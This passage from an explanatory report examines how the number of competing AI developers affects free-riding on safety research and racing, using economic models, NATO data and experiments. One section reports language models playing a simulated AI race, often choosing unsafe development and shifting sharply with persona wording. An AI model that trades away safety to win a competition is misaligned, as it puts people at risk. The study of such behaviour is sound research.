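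Cheaper computing power makes identical developers less safe if θ > α/β. Here, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by θ%, while 1% more computing power raises safety by α% and performance by β%. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but did not prove it in general.

They also found that a small subsidy to one developer can increase the danger, while a very large one can bring it close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the winner has plenty left for safety. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often increases the danger, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Free computing power for safety research carries a similar risk, since a developer that would have paid for the research anyway can move its own computing power to performance.

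### Free-riding and racing together

Emery and colleagues' model is one of two that include both free-riding and racing. In it, the risk of disaster depends on the safety spending of both the winner and the loser of the race. The more the loser's spending matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be developers that have fallen behind and cut corners to catch up. Each developer can also rely on the other's spending when safety depends on the sum of the two. Free-riding can therefore affect safety practice as well as research, because one developer's monitoring gives its rivals some protection without any effort of their own.

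In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), free-riding slows developers down. Each of two firms can release its system early or spend more time testing it. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, but because the systems rely on similar methods, the other firm learns from that release whether its own system is safe. When tests are reliable, the advantage of being first can make both firms release too soon. When tests are unreliable and the systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to wait for the other to release first, and fewer release early than would maximise their joint profit. This waiting may not be bad for the public, since Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best that neither firm releases early.

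Incident reports would strengthen this effect, because a firm that expects to read an honest account of its rival's failures has more to gain by waiting. The firm that goes first has a reason to keep its failures private, since publishing them would help a competitor that let it take the risk.

These models leave out customers who would pay more for a safe product, as businesses do in Tsoy's model. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, so it cannot show whether such customers would slow a race towards far more powerful systems. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model also leave out the decision to publish safety research. In Gan's model, each laboratory learns only from its own safety work.

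Adding that decision would probably make free-riding worse, because publishing protects a developer less if its rivals use part of the finding to go faster. In the earlier example of a developer that fears a rival's accident, publishing was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point. A method that would lower the chance by 0.6 points if the rival's speed stayed the same is therefore worth publishing. But if the rival goes faster and loses 30% of that gain, as in Gan's scenario, the chance falls by only 0.42 points, and the developer does better to keep the method to itself.

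## Can a shared outlook make up for larger numbers?

Most of the models so far assume that developers care only about their own gains. Real developers may also welcome each other's success, agree about how dangerous AI is, and expect each other to do their part. Twelve developers who share this outlook might do better than three who don't.

### Caring about rivals' success

In the earlier logarithmic model, each developer has a stake v in shared research, and developers fund it until the total, G, reaches v. Suppose each developer also counts a fraction w of every other developer's benefit. Another unit of research is then worth v/G to a developer directly, plus w × v/G for each of the N − 1 others, so developers keep funding it until G reaches v × (1 + w(N − 1)). The joint optimum is still N × v, so the group supplies a share (1 + w(N − 1))/N of it. The table gives this share for different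 values of w.

| Number of developers | w = −0.1 | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 6 | 8% | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 12 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 54% |

As a group of developers that care about each other grows, the share falls towards w but never below it. A weight of one third is therefore enough for a group of any size to do at least as well as three indifferent developers. Caring also limits the drop in research when newcomers divide a market. If developers split a stake of 90 and w is 0.5, three of them supply 60 units and ten supply about 50. If they are indifferent, three supply 30 and ten supply 9.

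Mild ill will has the opposite effect and matters much more in a large group. When each developer counts a rival's gain as a small loss to itself (w = −0.1), three developers still supply 27% of the optimum. Eleven or more supply nothing, because each unit of research would help so many rivals.

Developers may care about some rivals and not others. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, quote a promise the company made in 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. That implies a high w, but only towards rivals that OpenAI judges to have the right outlook.

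When developers care about only some of the others, part of the group can end up paying for all the research. Suppose the six frontier developers, four American-owned and two Chinese, have equal stakes v, and each gives a weight of 0.5 to other developers from its own country and none to the rest. An American developer would then fund research until the total reached 2.5 times v, and a Chinese one only until it reached 1.5 times v. The Americans would pay for everything, and supply would be 42% of the optimum, compared with 58% if each developer gave a weight of 0.5 to all the others.

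### Owning part of a rival

Shareholding can lead a company to value its rivals' gains even if it feels no goodwill towards them. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) studies firms whose research leaks to competitors and whose owners also hold shares in those competitors. Each firm's manager maximises the firm's own profit plus a fraction λ (lambda) of each rival's profit. The working-paper version (López and Vives, 2017) traces this fraction to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called it "effective sympathy" in 1881.

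If each of n firms owns a share α of every other firm, λ is α/(1 − (n − 2)α). Three firms that each own 10% of both others have a λ of about 0.11. Ten firms with the same 10% holdings have a λ of 0.5, but each firm's rivals together own 90% of it.

Overlapping ownership gives firms a reason to do more research, because they share in the savings it brings their rivals. It also gives them a reason to sell less, which keeps prices up, and a firm that sells less gains less from lower costs. With n firms and a straight-line demand curve, research rises only if the spillover is larger than 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two firms, a quarter with three and a thirteenth with twelve. The spillover from safety research that rivals can easily copy would probably exceed this threshold, especially in a larger group.

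Customers may still lose. Suppose three firms in the market from the earlier spillover example have complete spillovers and choose research and output at the same time, as in López and Vives's main model. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 nearly doubles each firm's research, from 16 units to 30, but it also cuts each firm's output from 65 to 60 and raises the price from 266 to 280. López and Vives cite research which found that airline tickets cost about 10% more on the average US route than they would without overlapping ownership.

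In *Free entry*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) conclude that more overlapping ownership harms welfare in most cases because it softens competition and discourages new firms from entering. Fewer new AI developers might reduce the danger of racing, but customers would be worse off. A regulator would also find it hard to tell whether developers had bought stakes in each other to share safety research or to avoid competing on price.

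### Enmity in a race

Ill will between developers also affects safety practice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

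A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its system is now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − μ/(e × n) when s is below 1.

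The risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product. If μ is 1, two teams at enmity 1 face a 50% risk, and so do five teams at enmity 0.4. Twelve teams are as safe as three at enmity 1 only if their enmity is 0.25.

Goodwill does less for safety in this model, where safety means safety practice rather than shared research. In the research model, a fixed amount of caring guarantees a fixed share of the optimum, however many developers there are. In the race, at any fixed level of enmity above zero, the risk approaches 100% as teams are added. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so its carelessness seldom affects the outcome, but cutting corners still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would in a smaller race.

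Adding teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. But μ is high only when capability matters far more than cutting corners, so the race is already fairly safe. At a μ of 1, the risk rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

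The model may also be too pessimistic. In its version with known capabilities, the team with the higher score is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can win the whole prize. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, considers a race between two developers in which the odds of winning change smoothly. The pressure to cut corners is then weaker, and it can disappear if the rival is careful. For example, a developer whose system has a 60% chance of being safe might face a rival whose system has a 90% chance. If the developer values the rival's success at 80% of its own, a win for the rival is worth 0.72 to it and its own win only 0.60, so it would do better to put more into safety.

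### Sharing the winner's prize

Developers could reduce enmity by agreeing to share profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a clause to the race model. Losing becomes less bad because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. If the winner donates half of its prize, and developers find the donations 20% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.28.

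If the winner donates everything, enmity stops mattering and no developer has a reason to cut corners. Bova and colleagues calculate that, in their main example, two developers would agree to this if they considered the donations at most about 42% as bad as a disaster. With five developers the limit rises to 67%, because the race without the agreement is more dangerous and each developer is less likely to win it.

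A larger group therefore gains more from a windfall clause, but it may have more trouble agreeing on one. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, so no developer can benefit from the others' promises while keeping its own prize. In a group of twelve, a single refusal would block it. The winner might also become powerful enough to break its promise. Developers that believe each other's promises should take more care in their own work, but the clause would not pay for safety research before somebody wins.

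### Agreeing about the danger

A developer's stake in safety research depends partly on how much danger it sees. Suppose eleven developers see little danger and have stakes of 10, while a twelfth is convinced of the danger and has a stake of 60. In the logarithmic model without caring, the twelfth funds 60 units and the others use them for free. If all twelve settled on the average view, each would have a stake of about 14, and supply would fall from 60 to about 14. A compromise on the size of the danger can therefore reduce shared research.

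For safety practice, a single convinced developer achieves much less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause its development. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks this would be relative to the benefit of winning safely.

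Suppose two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest where a small advantage in speed counts for a lot. According to the model's formulas, a state always races if it puts the harm at less than 1.6 times the benefit. If it puts the harm at more than 8.9 times the benefit, it pauses whatever its rival does. In between, it pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same danger, and leave differing beliefs to later work. But each state's thresholds depend only on its own estimate of the danger, so the formulas also apply when the states disagree. If one state thinks the harm is 10 times the benefit and the other thinks they are equal, the first pauses and the second races. The racing state then has an 82% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, only slightly lower than the 15% when both race.

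Askell and colleagues describe another problem with disagreement between companies. A company that sees little danger thinks it loses little by cutting corners on safety. More cautious companies foresee this and expect more harm if that company gets ahead, so they have less reason to hold back themselves. An overconfident company may also do too little about safety without meaning to, because it believes its system is already safe.

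Agreement helps only if the shared view is right. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of dismissing a real danger. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them dismiss it is 0.8% with three developers and practically zero with twelve, so somebody will almost certainly study it. If they all hold the same view, the chance is 20% however many there are.

The comparison reverses when every developer has to take a precaution, and a shared view does better. With independent judgements, the chance that all of them recognise the danger is 51% with three developers and 7% with twelve. With a shared view, it is 80% in both cases. Developers therefore do best if they disagree while they are looking for dangers and agree once somebody has found one. Published tests and incident reports help them agree, because a sceptical developer can check a finding on its own models.

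### Expecting others to do their part

Askell and colleagues ask when companies would develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same. By "cooperating" they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete for customers. In their example with two companies, each gets a payoff of *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the other cooperates, and *d* if neither does. If a company thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is larger than *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

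Five things therefore make cooperation more likely:

- high trust (a large p)
- large shared gains from cooperating (a large a)
- low exposure, meaning little harm from cooperating alone (a higher b)
- low advantage from letting the other cooperate alone (a small c)
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates (a low d)

For example, let a be 10, b −4, c 8 and d 2. A company should then cooperate only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. Raising a or b by 4, or lowering c or d by 4, reduces this threshold to 50%. But if c were larger than a, the company would do better by cutting corners even if it were certain that the other would cooperate.

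OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its product would not fit most devices. Electronics companies had little to fear from a competitor that kept using lead solder, because European rules kept its products out of the market. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies, which had all suffered from the loss of public trust, set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants.

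Cooperation requires more trust in larger groups. Suppose cooperating is worthwhile only if every other company cooperates, and a company is 90% sure that each one will. It is then 81% sure of both rivals in a group of three, 59% sure of all five in a group of six, and 31% sure of all eleven in a group of twelve. At the 75% threshold, only the group of three cooperates. If better payoffs lower the threshold to 50%, the group of six also cooperates, but in a group of twelve each company would have to be about 94% sure of every other.

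Askell and colleagues argue that a company that shows more trust gives others a reason to return it, and that a loss of trust can spread in the same way. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because they can reward and punish each other later. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up AI development in small steps, so that a company never risks much at once. They also acknowledge that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, and this gets harder as the number of rivals grows.

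Expecting others to contribute to shared research does not always lead to more of it, because a free-rider responds by doing less. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their notes, saying that more trust makes cooperation less likely when each side prefers to do the opposite of the other. Trust increases research when developers must do some of their own to use other people's, or when a project needs money from several of them. Otherwise, trust mainly benefits safety practice.

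### The United States and China

The United States and China are only two parties, the fewest possible, but they share much less of an outlook than the leading American laboratories do. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies an enmity close to 1. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust and accusations of AI theft stand in the way of cooperation.

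The two governments agree about some of the danger. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account of the meeting also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". But War on the Rocks points out that the agreement includes no way to enforce or verify it.

Rivals can cooperate on safety without wishing each other well. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that renewed AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the early locks were simple enough to explain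 without revealing weapon secrets.

The locks example comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which discusses four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

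By these criteria, they find two areas less difficult than others. One is research on verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used for training. Verification methods need not reveal anything new about how to build better models, and both sides are more likely to trust a method they helped design. The other is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is harder because a rival can use the same computers or software to build more capable systems. Joint testing is also harder because tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, can involve secret information.

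US-China AI safety talks have so far stayed mostly in the easier areas. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is closer to a shared protocol than to joint testing. An investor quoted in the article said the real questions were whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi and Trump pledged greater cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen in November, but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Washington had restricted remote access to certain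 advanced chips.

American and Chinese scientists have more of a shared outlook than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries work together more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. A laboratory in Beijing can test and use a published American method without trusting the laboratory that produced it, but a promise to slow down would require each side to believe that the other was keeping it.

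Better relations should still do more for two rivals than for many. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ set to 1, cutting the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. The same cut among twelve teams reduces it only from 92% to 83%. But two governments count as two teams only if each can control its own developers. If the American companies keep racing each other, better relations with China will remove only part of the pressure on them.

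## What happens in alliances and experiments when the group grows?

Nobody can observe the same AI industry with three developers and then with twelve, but other groups offer partial tests of the theory. Military alliances show who pays for a shared good when some members are much larger than others, and laboratory experiments can change the size of a group while holding other things fixed. Both concern free-riding, while a newer set of experiments, from 2026, concerns racing.

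### Who pays for an alliance

In the mid-1960s the United States paid far more than its share of NATO's costs, although the Soviet Union threatened the European allies more. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, the economist Richard Zeckhauser recalls working on this puzzle with Olson at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1965.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated forces that deter a common enemy as a public good for the allies. As in Chamberlin's model, free protection from an ally acts like extra income, and a country spends part of it on other things. They therefore predicted that larger allies, which value protection more, would pay more than their share.

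The imbalance can be large even between allies of similar size. Suppose two countries have the preferences from the earlier budget example, so each would spend a fifth of its resources on defence if alone. One has 120 units of resources and the other has 100. In alliance, the first spends 22.2 units, or 18.5% of its resources, and the second spends 2.2 units.

To test the prediction, Olson and Zeckhauser compared 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, the United Kingdom 7.0%, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. They ranked the countries by size and by share spent, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was statistically significant, and differences in income per person did not explain it.

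The result depends a lot on individual countries. Excluding the United States lowers the correlation to 0.36, which is no longer significant, while excluding Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7% of it on defence, a larger share than any country except the United States, and it was using troops to suppress an independence movement in Angola. That spending served Portugal's own purposes, whether or not it also strengthened NATO.

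NATO's pipelines and supply depots provide a second test because the allies split the cost by negotiated, fixed percentages. Each ally therefore paid only part of the cost of another pipeline, but the full cost of any addition to its own forces. The figures below come from Olson and Zeckhauser's data for 1960.

| Share of the 14 members' total | United States | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
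| National income | 63% | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| Military budgets | 74% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Infrastructure costs | 37% | 13.8% | 2.2% |

Smaller members generally paid a larger share of their income towards infrastructure than larger members did, the reverse of the pattern for military budgets. The logarithmic model shows why fixed cost shares could matter. If three developers each have a stake of 30 and whoever orders a unit of research pays for all of it, they stop at 30 units in total. If each instead pays a third of every unit, each wants a total of 90, the joint optimum. But the cost-sharing rule may not be the only reason smaller members paid proportionally more, because the infrastructure was in continental Europe, eventually became the property of the host countries, and cost little compared with armies.

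Olson and Zeckhauser found signs of the same pattern outside NATO. Among 97 members of the United Nations, countries with larger economies tended to pay a higher proportion of their assigned contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. Among industrialised countries, the correlation between national income and the share of it given as foreign aid was 0.77 in one dataset and 0.44 in another, though the second was not quite statistically significant.

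They also allowed that a country in extreme danger may spend everything it saves through its allies' efforts on more defence of its own. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. If AI developers saw the danger that way, one developer's published research would not lead the others to cut their own.

The other exception is spending that also serves a member's private ends, as Portugal's did. Allies that distrust each other may keep larger armies in case they fall out, and these armies still deter the common enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore concluded that an alliance that loses unity might end up with more forces but worse coordination. This complicates the case for a shared outlook among laboratories. Those that don't trust each other's tests have to run their own, which means more testing and a better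 chance that somebody notices a flaw. The extra tests help other laboratories only if the results are published.

### Where the NATO pattern faded

Comparisons of NATO members' defence spending with their national income show little sign that small allies exploited large ones after 1967. One likely reason is that NATO changed its strategy that year to rely less on the threat of immediate nuclear retaliation. A nuclear deterrent can protect every member at once, but conventional troops mostly protect the territory where they are stationed. As conventional forces became more important, defence became less of a pure public good, and smaller countries had more reason to pay for their own.

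Sandler and Shimizu found the same pattern in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999-2010* using a measure of security burdens broader than defence budgets, with rich allies carrying a disproportionate share from 2004. They also found that exposed borders and the risk of terrorism explained most allies' defence spending better than the size of their economies or populations did. Threats had a visible effect again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when many members, especially the newer ones, raised their budgets substantially.

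Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, object to the original test because larger countries have wider military interests and would spend a larger share of their income on defence even if no ally took advantage of them. They therefore looked at growth in spending over time, since a change in the largest member's budget also changes how safe the smaller members are. *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, which covers 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, also compares changes in military spending and reports little evidence that the smaller members free-rode.

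The same objection applies to AI. A company whose models serve hundreds of millions of people needs more safety research for its own products than a small laboratory, so its larger budget does not prove that the small laboratory is free-riding. A better test would be whether smaller developers cut their research after a leader publishes more. This would be hard to test because developers release many findings at once and rarely disclose what they spend on safety.

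Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that a member of an alliance loses if another member leaves or falls to the enemy, whereas a firm in a market with few sellers gains if a competitor goes bankrupt. A leading AI developer wants its rivals to avoid disasters but also competes with them, so it may be less willing than a large ally to pay for their protection.

The NATO evidence mostly concerns unequal members of an existing group. It somewhat supports the claim that the members with the largest stakes pay the most, especially when the good is close to a pure public good. It does not show whether total contributions shrink when new members join.

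### Changing group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can test that question directly. In the usual game, each group member receives tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays only its owner, while one in the group account pays every member the same amount, including those who contributed nothing. The private return is the amount a contributor gets back from a token in the group account, as a fraction of what that token would have earned in the private account.

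Suppose a token kept in the private account earns 1 cent, the private return is 0.30, and the group has four members. A token in the group account then pays 0.3 cents to each member, or 1.2 cents in total. The group gains from every contribution, but the contributor loses 0.7 cents. A player who cares only about money should therefore keep every token, however large the group is.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 public goods experiments with 1,908 participants, mostly students who played for extra credit in their economics courses. Groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100 played for ten rounds, and each person received 50 tokens per round.

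With a private return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. With a private return of 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. With a private return of 0.03, contributions in groups of 40 dropped sharply over the ten rounds. Large groups can therefore do as well as small ones or better, as long as each contributor gets enough back.

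Some of the measured free-riding was absence. Each round lasted several days, and the experimenters counted students who missed a round as contributing nothing. In groups of 100, between 35% and 45% of students missed each of the later rounds. In groups of four with a private return of 0.30, absence reached 60%, which may explain part of the difference in contributions between small and large groups. But large groups' contributions did not depend on multi-day rounds. In three experiments that groups of 40 played for cash in a single session, contributions were even higher than in the matching experiments for course credit.

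An earlier experiment separated the effect of group size from that of private return. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups did worse only when the private return fell as the group grew. In groups of 4 with a return of 0.75 and groups of 10 with a return of 0.30, a contributed token is worth three times as much to the group as a token kept. Isaac and colleagues found that the groups of 4 consistently contributed more.

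As more AI developers divide a market, each one's private return from a finding falls in the same way. That return need not fall when the finding mainly lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm them all.

### Why the private return matters

Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute partly to encourage others to do the same. The contributor gains from this only if the others respond. With a private return of r, a contributor loses 1 − r on each token and gets back r for each token that others add. The contributor therefore breaks even if the other N − 1 members add an average of (1 − r)/(r × (N − 1)) tokens each for every token contributed.

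In a group of 4 with a return of 0.30, a member who contributes one token breaks even if the others add 0.78 tokens each. In a group of 100 with the same return, the others need to add only 0.02 each. In a group of 40 with a return of 0.03, they must add 0.83 each, and these groups behaved much like the groups of 4. Across all the experiments, contributions were lower where this break-even figure was higher. The figure doesn't explain everything, though. With a return of 0.75, it falls from 0.11 in groups of 4 to 0.003 in groups of 100, yet the larger groups did not contribute more.

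The table applies the formula to different numbers of AI developers. In the second column, each developer's private return stays at 0.30 as others join. In the third, the industry as a whole receives 1.5 times what a unit of research costs, and the developers share that value equally.

| Number of developers | Break-even response, return fixed at 0.30 | Break-even response, total value divided |
|---|---|---|
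| 3 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

As the group grows, each of the other developers has to do less to make a contribution worthwhile if the return stays fixed, but slightly more if the developers divide a fixed value. The formula assumes that others respond equally in both cases, which may be optimistic for twelve companies.

In later experiments with up to 100 people, large groups whose members got back almost nothing from their own contributions still provided the good about as well as small groups whose members got back much more. However, small changes in this return strongly affected how much the large groups contributed. These results count against Olson's claim that a very large group will provide nothing without coercion or private rewards, but they fit the weaker claim that large groups provide much less than the best amount.

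The number of rounds matters too. Isaac and colleagues tested experienced groups of 10 with a private return of 0.30. Average contributions fell from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8% in two 40-round experiments, and from 51% to 19% in one 60-round experiment. Contributions declined more slowly when players expected more rounds, which suggests that people contribute partly because they hope for cooperation later. AI developers deal with each other repeatedly and have no known final round, so they should be able to keep cooperating more easily than these players. But a developer that expects one powerful system to settle the competition may see a final round approaching.

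Other differences make the experiments a poor guide to how much companies would give. The players were equally rich, and nobody lost business when another player gained. Some players gave tokens away in the last round, when this could no longer influence anyone. Students may do this out of fairness or enjoyment, but a manager has to justify the cost to investors. The effect of the private return probably applies to companies better than the level of generosity does, because a company has at least as much reason as a student to notice what it gets back. The group sizes apply least well. The closest comparison to few developers versus many is between groups of 4 and 10, where size alone made little difference.

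### Two people in a race

Free-riding players leave a shared account short of money. In a race, players can also harm themselves by taking risks to get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where pairs of people played rival technology companies. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 completed the experiment.

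In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points immediately. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 in a tie. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

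With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe development for nine rounds earn 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe development earn 6.8 on average. But if one player chooses unsafe development once and the other always plays safe, the first wins the whole prize and earns 99 on average, and the other gets 8.6. As in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small lapse in safety is enough to win, so both players have reason to fear that the other will choose unsafe development.

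From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and the difference between it and the higher risks was small to moderate.

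The paper's main finding, about falling behind, comes from an unplanned analysis, and the evidence for it is borderline. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development. This was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

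The rival's last move was a better predictor. After one player chose unsafe development, the odds that the other would do so in the next round were roughly twice as high. Even this result was weaker in the researchers' preregistered analysis, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers caution against reading any of these patterns as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

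If companies respond to each other in the same way, a developer that visibly skips a safety step may lead others to skip it too. Having more competitors would then make it more likely that at least one skips the step. If each rival had an independent 10% chance of skipping it, a developer would see at least one do so 19% of the time with two rivals, 41% with five and 69% with eleven. This assumes that developers react to the most careless rival and not to what most of them do. An experiment with pairs cannot test that assumption.

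### Races with more than two companies

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to up to five companies, but with language models as the players. They ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models, and recorded 6,120 decisions. The same model played every company in a race.

| Share of choices that were unsafe | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
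|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding companies had no consistent effect, and the difference between the two models was much larger than any difference between group sizes. Pham and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the effect of group size alone, because adding companies also lengthened the prompt and changed the payoffs. The companies divide 4 points of benefit each round, and each safe company gives up 1 point. If everyone plays safe, each company gains 0.33 points a round in a group of three, breaks even in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five. This makes safety less attractive in larger groups, though it matters less because the winner's prize stays at 100.

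People took part only in the two-player game, so the comparison with language models is limited to pairs. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People also varied far more from one another than copies of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

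Small changes in wording could matter more than the rules of the game. Describing a model's company executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, changed the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, by contrast, willingness to take risks in the gambling task was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

The models may also have misunderstood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the models in the larger races. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people or companies in this game, although the results may be relevant to AI agents that advise or act for competing businesses.

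These races also leave out a shared catastrophe. A setback takes away only the winner's points, so players bear all of the risk they take. Participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time, so companies might take even more risk if others would bear some of the harm. A shared danger could also make companies more careful, because staying behind would no longer keep them safe and each would have a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. Testing this would require experiments with human groups of several sizes in which all players share the danger.

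## What do AI developers share today, and who does the work?

AI developers publish papers, hire safety staff, report incidents and make promises about slowing down, and this record can be compared with the experiments. Outsiders have tried to count some of this activity, and in every count so far, a few developers do most of the work.

### Who publishes safety research

The most useful count of developers' safety papers is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index lists papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as work on interpretability or tests for dangerous abilities. It excludes model cards and papers on capabilities or hallucinations. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the watchdog site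 AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
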